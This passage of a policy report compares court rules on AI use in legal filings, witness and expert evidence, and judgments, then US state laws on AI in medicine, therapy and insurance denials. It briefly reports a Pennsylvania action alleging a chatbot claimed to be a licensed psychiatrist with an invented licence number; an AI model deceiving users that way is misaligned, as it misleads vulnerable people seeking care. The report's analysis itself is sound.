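Extra checking is a serious risk for lawyers who haven't read the cases they cite but little burden for those whose citations are sound, so the lawyers most likely to file false citations have the most reason not to declare AI use. A judge who is reassured when a lawyer declares nothing would then check less carefully the filings that most need it. With compliance this low, it makes sense for judges to check every filing as if the lawyer might have used AI, and the declaration adds little.

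Lawyers may also worry about people other than the judge. The court's promise doesn't bind clients, who may question the fee, and legal analysts were among the groups whose trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. No study seems to have tested how judges or clients react to a declaration in a court filing.

### Certifying the citations instead

Ontario's main rule requires a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) to sign a statement that she is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum". The duty applies whether or not she used AI, so there is no stigma in signing and no need to decide what counts as AI. Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to similarly require that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

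*Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026) exposed two weaknesses in Ontario's version. Justice Myers of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice examined a factum by the lawyer Khalid Parvaiz. It cited real cases, with correct citations, but seven paragraphs attributed words to the judges that they had never written. Parvaiz had also left out the certificate. The motion went ahead anyway, and Myers raised the omission only after he had decided the motion and the other side had pointed out the apparent hallucinations.

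The other weakness is the wording. Every case in those paragraphs was authentic, so Parvaiz could probably have signed the certificate truthfully. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" might cover an invented quotation, depending on how judges read it. An easier fix would be to require a paragraph number for every quotation, which lawyers usually give and Parvaiz's citations lacked.

Parvaiz denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers couldn't understand how anyone could invent seven passages by misreading, but he had no way to inspect computer records or cross-examine the lawyer, so he made no finding and referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario. Under a disclosure rule alone, finding a violation would have required proof that Parvaiz used AI, whereas Myers could establish that the quotations were false by reading the cases.

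The judge had dealt with an earlier case, *Ko v. Li*, in which the lawyer apologized for citing fake cases. He declined to hold her in contempt and instead required her to take training courses and not to bill her client for the motion. She later admitted she had been untruthful at the hearing, and he referred the matter to the Attorney General for prosecution. These cases give lawyers a good reason to be honest once they are caught, but little new reason to declare AI use beforehand.

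### American judges go their own ways

American courts issued their first orders on AI use while the *Mata* lawyers were still waiting for their penalty. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. They filed the certificate when they first appeared in the case, so they were mostly making promises about documents they hadn't written yet. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned AI in the preparation of any filing, but exempted legal databases and internet search engines. Both kinds of product have since added AI-generated answers, so it is now unclear whether a lawyer who reads one while preparing a filing breaks the ban.

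Maura Grossman, former federal judge Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown argued in *Judicature* in 2023 that court orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use are unnecessary. In their view, Rule 11 and lawyers' professional duties already cover false citations. They also argued that orders that vary from judge to judge confuse lawyers, add cost and discourage legitimate uses that could help people who can't afford a lawyer. An order that demands details of how a lawyer used AI may also reveal her strategy, which the law normally lets her keep private.

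The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, came to a similar conclusion. In November 2023 it proposed requiring filers to certify that they had either not used generative AI or had reviewed its output for accuracy. Most comments on the proposal were critical. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule, reminded lawyers of their existing duties and warned that using AI would not excuse breaching them.

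*Mata* supports this position, since Castel had all the power he needed. But those duties were in force throughout, and the database still grew to more than 2,300 decisions. A certificate could plausibly help lawyers who have never heard of hallucinations, because it mentions the problem just as they sign, while Rule 11 wouldn't prompt them to look for it. However, *Kapahi* suggests that some lawyers overlook the certificate too.

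### Northern Ireland's version

Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice, Siobhan Keegan, signed a practice direction on 23 November 2026 that combines several of these approaches and takes effect on 6 January 2027. According to Irish Legal News' *NI*, whoever signs, files or relies on a document is responsible for it, however they produced it. Anyone who uses AI must verify the result independently, and checking it with another AI system doesn't count. Nobody has to volunteer that they used AI in an argument, but a judge can order them to disclose whether and how they used it, and whether they verified it. If they don't comply, the court can reject the document, impose costs or refer a lawyer to the regulator.

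Ireland has moved the same way. Lawyers read a March 2026 Court of Appeal ruling as creating a general duty to disclose AI research, according to Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI*. The High Court direction that took effect in September instead requires verification in every case and disclosure only when a judge asks, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*.

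Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use when a judge asks fits the evidence better than a standing duty to disclose. It puts no burden on careful users, and judges ask when they already have a reason to. But in *Hussein*, the lawyer answered only after four directions from the court, so a judge's question isn't always enough either.

*Hussein* and *Kapahi* make a useful test of all these rules.

| Rule | *Hussein*: invented cases | *Kapahi*: invented quotations, AI use denied |
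|---|---|---|
| Declare AI content (Federal Court) | broken | broken only if someone proves AI use |
| No AI in filings (Newman) | broken, unless Visto.ai counts as a legal database | broken only if someone proves AI use |
| Certify that authorities are authentic (Ontario) | certificate false, though perhaps signed in good faith | certificate missing, but it would have been true |
| Verify AI material (Northern Ireland) | broken | unclear, but the signer is responsible anyway |
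| General duty not to mislead the court | broken | broken |

The general duty covers both cases, but like every other rule in the table, it is enforced only after the fact. By the time a judge discovers a false citation, someone has usually wasted hours looking for the case. AI rules are meant to prevent this, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. No court seems to have compared its false citations before and after its rule, or with those in a similar court without a rule. False citations rose steeply in 2025, when many rules were already in force, and their fall in 2026 coincided with both better models and heavier penalties.

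### People without lawyers

Most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and Canadian trackers show the same pattern. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts* (Mach, 2026) describes some of the people in Canada who turned to AI, including a man from Nigeria appealing the rejection of his refugee claim and a woman suing over her detention in a hospital. Many people represent themselves in court, so these cases don't prove that they are more careless than lawyers. In 65% of Canadian family cases active in 2024 and 2025, at least one side had no lawyer at some point, and 37% of those who asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal in 2025 had no lawyer.

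A ban would hurt people without lawyers the most, since a lawyer who gives up AI still has her training. Disclosure is easy for them, because anyone can write that a chatbot drafted paragraphs 20 to 30. Verification is much harder. A litigant can look up a case on CanLII, a free Canadian database, but deciding whether it supports her argument takes skills she probably doesn't have. In *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*, the barrister John Keers objects that the direction holds people without lawyers to the same standard as professionals, though they may be less able to meet it. He welcomes the direction's safeguards but wants clearer rules and practical support.

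As worded, Ontario's rule requires "the party's lawyer" to sign the certificate, so it doesn't cover self-represented people, who are responsible for most false citations. The Federal Court applies its notice to everyone. Lawyers already have duties as officers of the court and self-represented people don't, but the court thought it would be unfair to put extra AI duties only on self-represented people.

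Courts also have to protect the other side, which pays its own lawyers to search for cases that don't exist. Canadian judges told Mach that filings from self-represented people have become cleaner but longer, and take more work to verify. Susan Griffin, a British Columbia appeal judge, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). In August 2026 a Nova Scotia court threw out a man's appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings, finding the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct" (Mach, 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*).

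Software could do some of the citation checking before anyone is harmed. The legal research company Courtready indexed the Federal Court's decisions from January 2025 to August 2026 and checked whether the name of each cited case matched its neutral citation, the code a court gives each ruling. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports 38 mismatches in nearly 2,500 decisions, about 1.5%. These were the court's own errors, and Courtready treated them as innocent mistakes, so a wrong citation isn't proof of AI use.

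Courtready's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, says the audit wasn't technically difficult and wants courts to run similar checks on their decisions before publishing them. A registry could do the same for incoming documents and tell a litigant at the counter that a case doesn't exist. The check wouldn't catch a made-up quotation unless the software also searched the text of the case, but it would work equally well whether people declare AI use, hide it or have never heard of the rule.

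## Why do courts restrict AI more in evidence than in argument?

Software can check a citation because the cited case exists outside the brief, but nobody can look up a witness's memory. If a barrister writes that an earlier ruling supports her client, the judge can read the ruling, and it makes no difference whether the barrister or a chatbot found it. If a witness writes that a traffic light was red, that statement has value as evidence only because he saw the light.

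Courts mostly let lawyers use AI in arguments as long as someone answers for the result, but they try to keep it out of what witnesses say because it can change their evidence. Suppose a witness told his solicitor, "I think it was red, but I was looking at my phone", and a chatbot tidied this into "The light was red." The new sentence may be true, but it is no longer his evidence, and nobody could tell that from reading the statement. Expert reports fall in between. An engineer's opinion about why a bridge failed depends on her judgment, but also on calculations that another engineer can repeat.

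### The Civil Justice Council's final report

The Civil Justice Council published its final report on 29 October 2026, with 15 recommendations that follow this division between evidence and argument. Witnesses of fact, meaning people who testify about what they saw or did, would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The working group's reason, quoted in Legal Futures, is "to ensure that the evidence is given in their own words". Experts would have to declare any AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their pleadings and written arguments. The recommendations are not binding until the committee that writes the civil courts' rules adopts them.

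The Civil Justice Council noted in its interim report that an English law firm, Garfield Law, already uses an AI platform to draft simple claims. The firm's regulator requires it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for the work. A comparable arrangement couldn't work for a witness, because a solicitor can't answer for what someone else remembers.

Most people who responded to the consultation seem to have agreed that lawyers' existing professional duties are enough for pleadings and arguments. The Council's June update found a strong consensus on this, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. But Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for "new rules on transparency" alongside training, New Law Journal reports. The Council had worried that declarations about AI use in arguments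 would raise more questions for judges and add to delays.

Witness statements caused more concern. Some respondents feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The law firm CMS quotes a response supporting a declaration because an AI-drafted statement might contain conclusions the witness would never have reached.

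The main objection was to the wording of the interim report's proposed declaration that AI had not generated the content of a trial statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. CMS expected arguments about what "generating content" means, and concluded that the safest course for now was to keep AI out of all witness statements. The Council had proposed no new rule for statements outside a trial, such as a solicitor's summary of the case so far, so its proposal was already discouraging AI use where it would not apply, before any rule existed.

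The final wording, "generated or influenced its substantive content", is broader than the interim wording in one way and narrower in another. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that even routine preparation and research might count as influence. A witness who asks a chatbot to put her old emails in order, and then writes her statement from memory, may have been influenced without copying a word. But "substantive" might allow rephrasing that doesn't change the meaning, which the interim wording forbade. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool.

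This leaves the witness to judge whether AI changed the substance, and even an honest witness may be unable to tell. Someone who has read "The light was red" several times may come to remember a red light.

The two reports also differ on who signs the declaration. The interim report proposed the lawyer, while the final report assigns it to the witness. Declarations from both would cover more than a declaration from either one, because the lawyer can't tell whether the witness discussed the events with a chatbot before the interview, and the witness can't tell whether the lawyer's software reworded the draft.

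### Is a solicitor's rewording any better?

It can seem odd for courts to worry about a chatbot's phrasing in witness statements when they have long accepted a solicitor's. Solicitors usually prepare these statements, so many were never in the witness's own words. Even the stricter rules of the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes in England and Wales, let a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting". The lawyer must sign a certificate, and the content can't go beyond the notes or recording of what the witness said.

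One possible reason is that a solicitor who prepares a witness's statement has heard the witness speak and can lose her career for inventing evidence, while a chatbot tends to fill gaps in the account with whatever usually happens. But a solicitor also knows which details would win the case, so an unscrupulous one may be more dangerous than a chatbot.

Keeping the original would guard against both risks. The interim report noted that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep notes or audio of the interview. If the recording survives, a judge can compare it with the statement, whether a person or AI reworded it. The Council applied similar reasoning to foreign-language statements when it asked whether to permit publicly available machine translation, since the other side would have the original and could check the translation.

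Automatic transcription is a weak point because the Council treated it as harmless administrative use, and the interim report found no general rule requiring a lawyer to verify the result. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". A transcript with errors is an unreliable record, so the audio needs to be kept too.

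### What experts would have to explain

The interim report accepted that an expert's evidence "may properly include AI generated material" if the expert identifies and explains it. For example, a forensic accountant who uses AI to sort 50,000 transactions can describe her method, and the other side's accountant can check a sample. The Council also wanted a level playing field between experts, which hidden AI use could undermine.

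The interim report would have made experts name their AI tools. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who helped lead the working group, now expects this to be required only in exceptional cases. The declaration might instead cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for the task. So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, reports that in November 2026 she urged experts to start disclosing AI use without waiting for the rule. She advised them to raise any planned use with the solicitors who instruct them, and warned that those who did not disclose it could face searching questions in court. She was more worried about "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

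*Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, suggests that disclosing the method won't always be enough. An independent social worker, acting as an expert, used Microsoft Copilot to help write a parenting assessment, assessments of possible carers and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and couldn't give that work much weight. Another expert can't recheck a parenting assessment like a calculation, because it depends on what the assessor noticed when she met the family. In that respect it is closer to a witness statement.

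Other expert failures are easier to find. In *Kohls v Ellison*, the court excluded the testimony of an expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation because his declaration cited two academic articles that AI had invented, as Mosby describes in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*. Anyone could have found the error by looking for the articles.

Disclosure rules are probably more likely to work for expert witnesses than for journal authors, because an opposing barrister can ask an expert under oath whether she used AI. The question is worth asking, since a fifth of the experts in Bond Solon's survey had used it. But experts may also face a heavier penalty for disclosing. A journal's reviewers might quietly think less of an author who admits using AI, while an opposing barrister's job is to use the admission against the expert as much as possible.

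### A ban that the witness signs

The New South Wales practice note discussed earlier bans AI-generated affidavits and witness statements, and requires each affidavit or statement to include a declaration of compliance. In exceptional cases, a party can ask the court for permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit, but must explain the proposed use in detail. Experts in New South Wales also need the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. The Civil Justice Council decided against requiring permission.

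The signed statement strengthens the ban. In New South Wales every affidavit needs the statement, so a clerk can easily see when one is missing, whereas in Canada's Federal Court a missing declaration may mean that nobody used AI. Witnesses also learn of the ban when they sign, and a witness who has broken it has to sign a falsehood. In the earlier model, that raises both the penalty for being caught and the discomfort of cheating. English courts can already treat a knowing falsehood in a witness statement as contempt.

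People can sign and still break the rule, though. ICML's reviewers also had to affirm that they had followed their policy, and many broke it anyway. The rule is also hard on a witness who asked a chatbot for help before hearing of the ban. He can't truthfully sign the statement he has, and starting again from memory won't help much if the chatbot has changed what he remembers.

Two other Australian courts rely less on bans. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria issued a practice note that allows AI and holds people responsible for their documents whether or not they used it (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*). The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia followed in June with a practice direction that requires court users to make sure evidence is authentic and forbids them to use AI to alter it misleadingly (Carolino,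 2026, *FCFCOA practice direction on AI use lists obligations for all court users*). If asked, they must explain which tool they used and how they reviewed its output. The court can disregard affected material, order costs or refer a lawyer to the regulator. The direction covers products whether or not their makers call them AI, which avoids some arguments about definitions but includes a lot of ordinary software.

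| Court or body | Witness of fact | Expert | Lawyer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Justice Council (proposed) | declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance | declares AI that did, in enough detail to test it | no declaration |
| New South Wales Supreme Court | may not use AI to generate content, and says so in the document | needs leave for AI drafting | verifies in the document that citations are real, accurate and relevant |
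| Supreme Court of Victoria | responsible for the document, with or without AI | responsible for the document, with or without AI | responsible for the document, with or without AI |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | keeps evidence authentic and explains AI use if asked | certifies having read the direction | verifies AI output and explains its use if asked |

The Victorian and family court rules are easier to obey honestly, but they give a judge little protection against the tidied sentence about the traffic light, because the witness who signed it may sincerely believe it is accurate and the judge has no particular reason to ask about AI.

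### How would a breach come to light?

The best-documented discovery of a witness using AI to prepare evidence happened by accident in an English rape trial. The defence challenged the complainant, the only prosecution witness, about where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant went home and found screenshots showing their location. When the prosecution tried to use these, the defence asked for the phone's full contents. The download contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

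The trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial was impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *R v FGD* (2026) and ordered a retrial. The judges confirmed that coaching a witness is forbidden, whether a person or an AI does it, and quoted an earlier ruling on why: "Recollections change. Memories are contaminated." But police had apparently recorded the complainant's main evidence in an interview years before the AI preparation, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. A human coach also usually leaves no full record, while here the jury could read everything the AI had suggested. The court didn't have the complainant's prompts, however, and a witness who deleted the documents would have left the jury with even less.

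The Civil Justice Council's declaration wouldn't have caught this. It covers civil cases and concerns the written statement, so even in a civil case a witness could sign it truthfully and then rehearse with a chatbot the night before the hearing. The Court of Appeal asked the bodies responsible for criminal procedure to consider rules, and said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI.

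Cross-examination can reveal breaches of a more ordinary kind. A barrister might ask a witness to explain a phrase in his statement that he would never use himself, or notice that the witness is much less certain in person than on paper. But the phrase may have come from his solicitor, and a witness who has studied his statement can probably explain the phrase well enough. AI detectors would help little, since they can't show whether polishing changed the statement's meaning.

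Drafts are better evidence, but in England legal privilege normally lets a party keep them from the other side. They may be more useful to an honest witness than to an opponent. QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), from the Queensland Law Society's magazine, advises lawyers who use a chatbot to tidy a statement to keep the first draft, in case they later have to show that the edits added nothing false. A file's metadata might show when someone edited it and with what program, though the Civil Justice Council warned that AI is getting better at manipulating metadata too.

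Searching phones would find more, but it would also do serious harm. The Court of Appeal was concerned about how broad the phone order was, and warned that using AI could expose complainants in sexual cases to more intrusive investigation. Some witnesses might not report a crime if they expected such searches.

Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* (2026) describes another English case, in which the judge rejected all of a man's evidence, including his written statement, after it emerged that he was being coached through smart glasses during cross-examination. The coach may well have been a person rather than an AI. For a witness who is also a party, having all their evidence rejected could decide the case, and that risk may deter some people even if the chance of being caught is small.

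None of these people had signed a declaration about AI, because no rule required one, so the cases can't show how often witnesses would sign falsely. No court seems to have reported a false declaration under the New South Wales rule. Witnesses may be obeying the rule, or they may be breaking it without being caught.

### Judges' own use of AI

Judges have set limits for themselves that resemble those for witnesses more than those for lawyers. Judges publish their reasons and a higher court can check them, so a judgment is partly like an argument. But the parties are also entitled to have the judge decide, even if a chatbot's reasoning would be sound. Victoria's guidelines, issued with its practice note, bar judges from using generative AI to make decisions. They let judges and court staff use approved tools to find and summarize case materials, prepare chronologies, help with legal research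 and proofread, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence.

An AI chronology could influence a judge's decision as well as a witness's memory, but the judge can still check it against the documents, while the witness has only what he remembers.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) commits judges to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) attributes the cautious optimism to Sir Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls (the country's most senior civil judge), who also chaired the Civil Justice Council's working group.

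One English judge, Her Honour Judge Hesford, used AI openly in a case about the care of an injured child whose parents had learning and cognitive difficulties. The Law Gazette reports that she wrote a full judgment, then used the judiciary's secure version of Copilot to produce a simplified version and a bullet-point summary, and appended both with everyone's agreement. The title of the Family Court's *Re B* mentions the use of AI. The parents would have struggled to spot a mistake in the summaries, but their lawyers could check them against the full judgment.

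The Federal Court of Canada was earlier and stricter. In December 2023, when it began asking lawyers to declare AI use, it promised not to use AI to make its own judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Outsiders would struggle to tell if a judge broke that promise, because nobody cross-examines judges about their drafts. A lawyer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a ruling can only appeal against its content.

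## In medicine, which AI uses must be disclosed and which are forbidden?

A patient who reads a message about her test results usually can't tell whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote it, and unlike a litigant, she has no lawyer to check it for her. In the United States, states have written most of the rules on medical AI, and most of these rules assume that AI may help with care as long as a licensed person makes the decisions. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted more than 280 health AI bills by the summer of 2026, of which 33 had become law, in 22 states.

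Some states require notice when AI communicates with patients or helps diagnose them, with one large exception in California. Several forbid the use of AI as a therapist, and several forbid insurers from denying care based on AI output alone. None of the laws described below prohibits physicians from using AI to help with a diagnosis.

### Notice in California and Texas

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about her health must tell her that generative AI produced the message and how to reach a person. A letter or email must carry the notice at the top, an online chat must show it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. The law exempts appointment reminders, bills, and messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.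 AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces the text.

The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break the rule. In 2024 the boards expected to set up a way to file complaints, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). But a patient who gets an unlabelled AI message may never learn that AI wrote it, and so may not know to complain.

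Texas has two laws requiring notice of AI use, and a doctor's review doesn't remove that duty under either. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment to tell the patient and to review any records the AI creates. The law doesn't specify when or how to tell the patient.

The other law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. It requires that patients who interact with an AI system during care receive a plain written notice by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" but expects the authorities to require notice before or during the interaction. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025) says the notice can be a link to a web page. The attorney general must give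 violators 60 days to fix the problem before suing. In the earlier threshold model, this grace period makes the loss from a first discovery close to zero, unless a licensing board steps in.

If software flags a shadow on a chest scan and the doctor agrees and writes to the patient herself, Texas requires her to mention the software, but California's AB 3030 doesn't apply because no AI wrote the message. California also requires no disclosure if a chatbot drafts the letter and she reads it before sending.

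### What the review exemption rewards

The exemption gives clinics that would rather not label their messages a reason to have someone check them, which protects patients more than a label does. It also makes the label more informative. If a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted messages and clinicians review 900 of them, AB 3030 requires a label on only the other 100, so the label in effect means that no clinician checked the message. If all 1,000 needed a label, a patient couldn't tell whether anyone had checked hers. The required wording doesn't explain this, though, and few patients will have read the statute.

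The law doesn't define a review or require anyone to record one. A doctor with 50 drafts to get through in a day might spend a minute and a half checking each against the patient's record, or 75 minutes in total. Another might glance at each for five seconds and finish in about four minutes. Both can claim the exemption, so the second doctor's patients get no warning, although they need one more than patients whose messages carry a label.

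Doctors have other reasons to read carefully, since they are responsible for a wrong dose no matter who typed it. But drafts that are nearly always fine tempt them to stop checking. It would help if the law required the reviewer's name on the message, much as Ontario requires a lawyer's signature under her citations. The patient would then know whom to ask, though the name wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read the message.

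### What states forbid

Other states have copied the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including therapy through internet-based AI. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but remains responsible for the results. AI may also propose a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own treatment decisions or detect emotions. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what it is for and get the client's agreement, which can't be given by accepting general terms of use.

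The Illinois act limits AI to tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and it counts reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication. A therapist there who asks a chatbot to draft a kind reply to a distressed client, then corrects and sends it, seems to break the law. A doctor in California who did the same wouldn't have to disclose the AI's role.

The Illinois act leaves physicians off its list of licensed professionals, presumably to exempt psychiatrists from its limits on AI, but read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, and the act doesn't define a violation. If each conversation counts as one, a company whose chatbot has talked to a thousand people in Illinois could owe $10 million. If the whole service counts as one, the company would owe at most $10,000 and could treat the fine as a business expense.

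*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their rules differ considerably. Colorado and Maine follow Illinois closely. Vermont lets mental health professionals use AI if they review and approve the services, and it bans companies from offering treatment without a professional, except in approved research. According to Manatt Health, Rhode Island requires a therapist who uses companion-style AI and records the session to first inform the client in writing and get the client's consent. Tennessee forbids companies to advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

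California's SB 903 would have prevented companion chatbots from providing or advertising psychotherapy, Vargas reported in September in *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), but signed a broader bill, AB 1979.

According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), AB 1979 requires clinics to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software advises them. It also forbids clinics to let AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or direct unlicensed staff to perform one. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

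| Law | What triggers it | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | generative AI communicates about a patient's health and no licensed provider reviews the message | a notice and a way to reach a person | action by medical boards or health facility regulators |
| Texas SB 1188 | a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | telling the patient and reviewing AI-made records | up to $5,000 per negligent violation, $25,000 if deliberate, $250,000 if someone deliberately used health data for profit |
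| Texas HB 149 | a patient interacts with AI during care | a plain written notice by the date of treatment | civil penalties after 60 days to put things right, or loss of licence |
| Illinois therapy act | anyone offers AI therapy, or a therapist uses AI beyond support tasks | stopping | up to $10,000 per violation |
| California AB 1979, from 2027 | a clinic lets AI do licensed work independently | stopping | action by medical boards or other licensing bodies |

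AB 1979 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, but most people who confide in a chatbot do so at home. Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI to use titles or phrases that imply a clinical licence (Hooper Lundy, *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*). A company that offers a sympathetic chatbot without calling it a therapist may fall outside both laws. Illinois has a similar gap, because its act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

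Other laws partly fill these gaps. Of the twelve chatbot laws that states had passed by the summer of 2026, ten require operators to ensure their systems can detect signs of suicidal thinking and respond appropriately, and six forbid chatbots from posing as mental health providers.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, under the state's existing medical licensing act rather than a special AI law. The state alleges that a chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number, and that the company was therefore practising medicine without a licence. As with invented citations in court, existing general duties may cover the worst cases without a legal definition of AI.

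### Denying insured care

Insurers increasingly use AI for prior authorization, the process of deciding before treatment whether to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. In 2026 Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota and Washington passed laws against denying care based on AI alone, according to Manatt Health and to Silverboard and colleagues.

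These rules apply only to denials. Georgia's law, for instance, lets insurers use AI to automate tasks and take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve every denial. That makes sense, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

Here too, a person can approve the AI's decision without really looking at it. Someone who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Some states give regulators a way to notice this. Washington requires insurers to report how many requests they denied with AI's help, and Maryland requires quarterly reports on denials that include whether AI played a part. A regulator who also knew how many reviewers an insurer employed could work out how long each denial took. A patient can't learn this from a notice about her own case, though the notice may prompt her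 to appeal.

A federal challenge could still unsettle some of these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The department backed xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's general AI law, which the state then narrowed. As of the summer, the department had taken no other action.

### How patients react to being told

The general penalty for admitting AI use also appears in medicine, but it is small for messages to patients. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each participant received three invented exchanges with a doctor, about a refill, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote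 some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors checked and barely changed. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as written by AI or by a person, or left it unlabelled, regardless of who had written it.

On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', and felt 0.43 points more cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when replies were labelled as AI-written than when they were labelled as human-written, and 0.09 points lower than when they had no label. The share of participants who were satisfied was 78% with the AI label, 82% with the human label and 81% with no label. The label's effect did not detectably vary with the seriousness of the topic.

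The label's effect also didn't seem to depend on who had written the reply, so the two results can be added. An AI reply labeled as AI would score about 0.21 points higher than a doctor's reply with no label. A clinic that discloses AI use might still have happier patients than one whose doctors write every reply, at least if those doctors write like the ones in the study. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 57, and most of those who reported their education had a degree. The AI replies came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

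Disclosing AI use in advertisements did more damage. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. One group's advertisement did not mention AI, while the other three groups read that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

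| Rating | No mention | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Competent | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Empathic | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Would make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Trust fell by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations and willingness to make an appointment by 0.28 to 0.41, which are both small effects. Surprisingly, using AI for paperwork reduced trust in the doctor nearly as much as using it for treatment, and none of the differences between the three kinds of use was statistically significant.

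Because the researchers assigned the advertisements at random, the added mention must have caused the difference, but the reason is less clear. The comparison advertisement had no extra statement, so some of the reaction might be to a doctor who thinks it worth advertising how she does her paperwork. The ratings were also of an invented doctor and had no consequences for the people giving them. Someone who rates a doctor 3.2 out of 5 for "would make an appointment" might still book with her if they were ill and the next doctor had a six-week wait.

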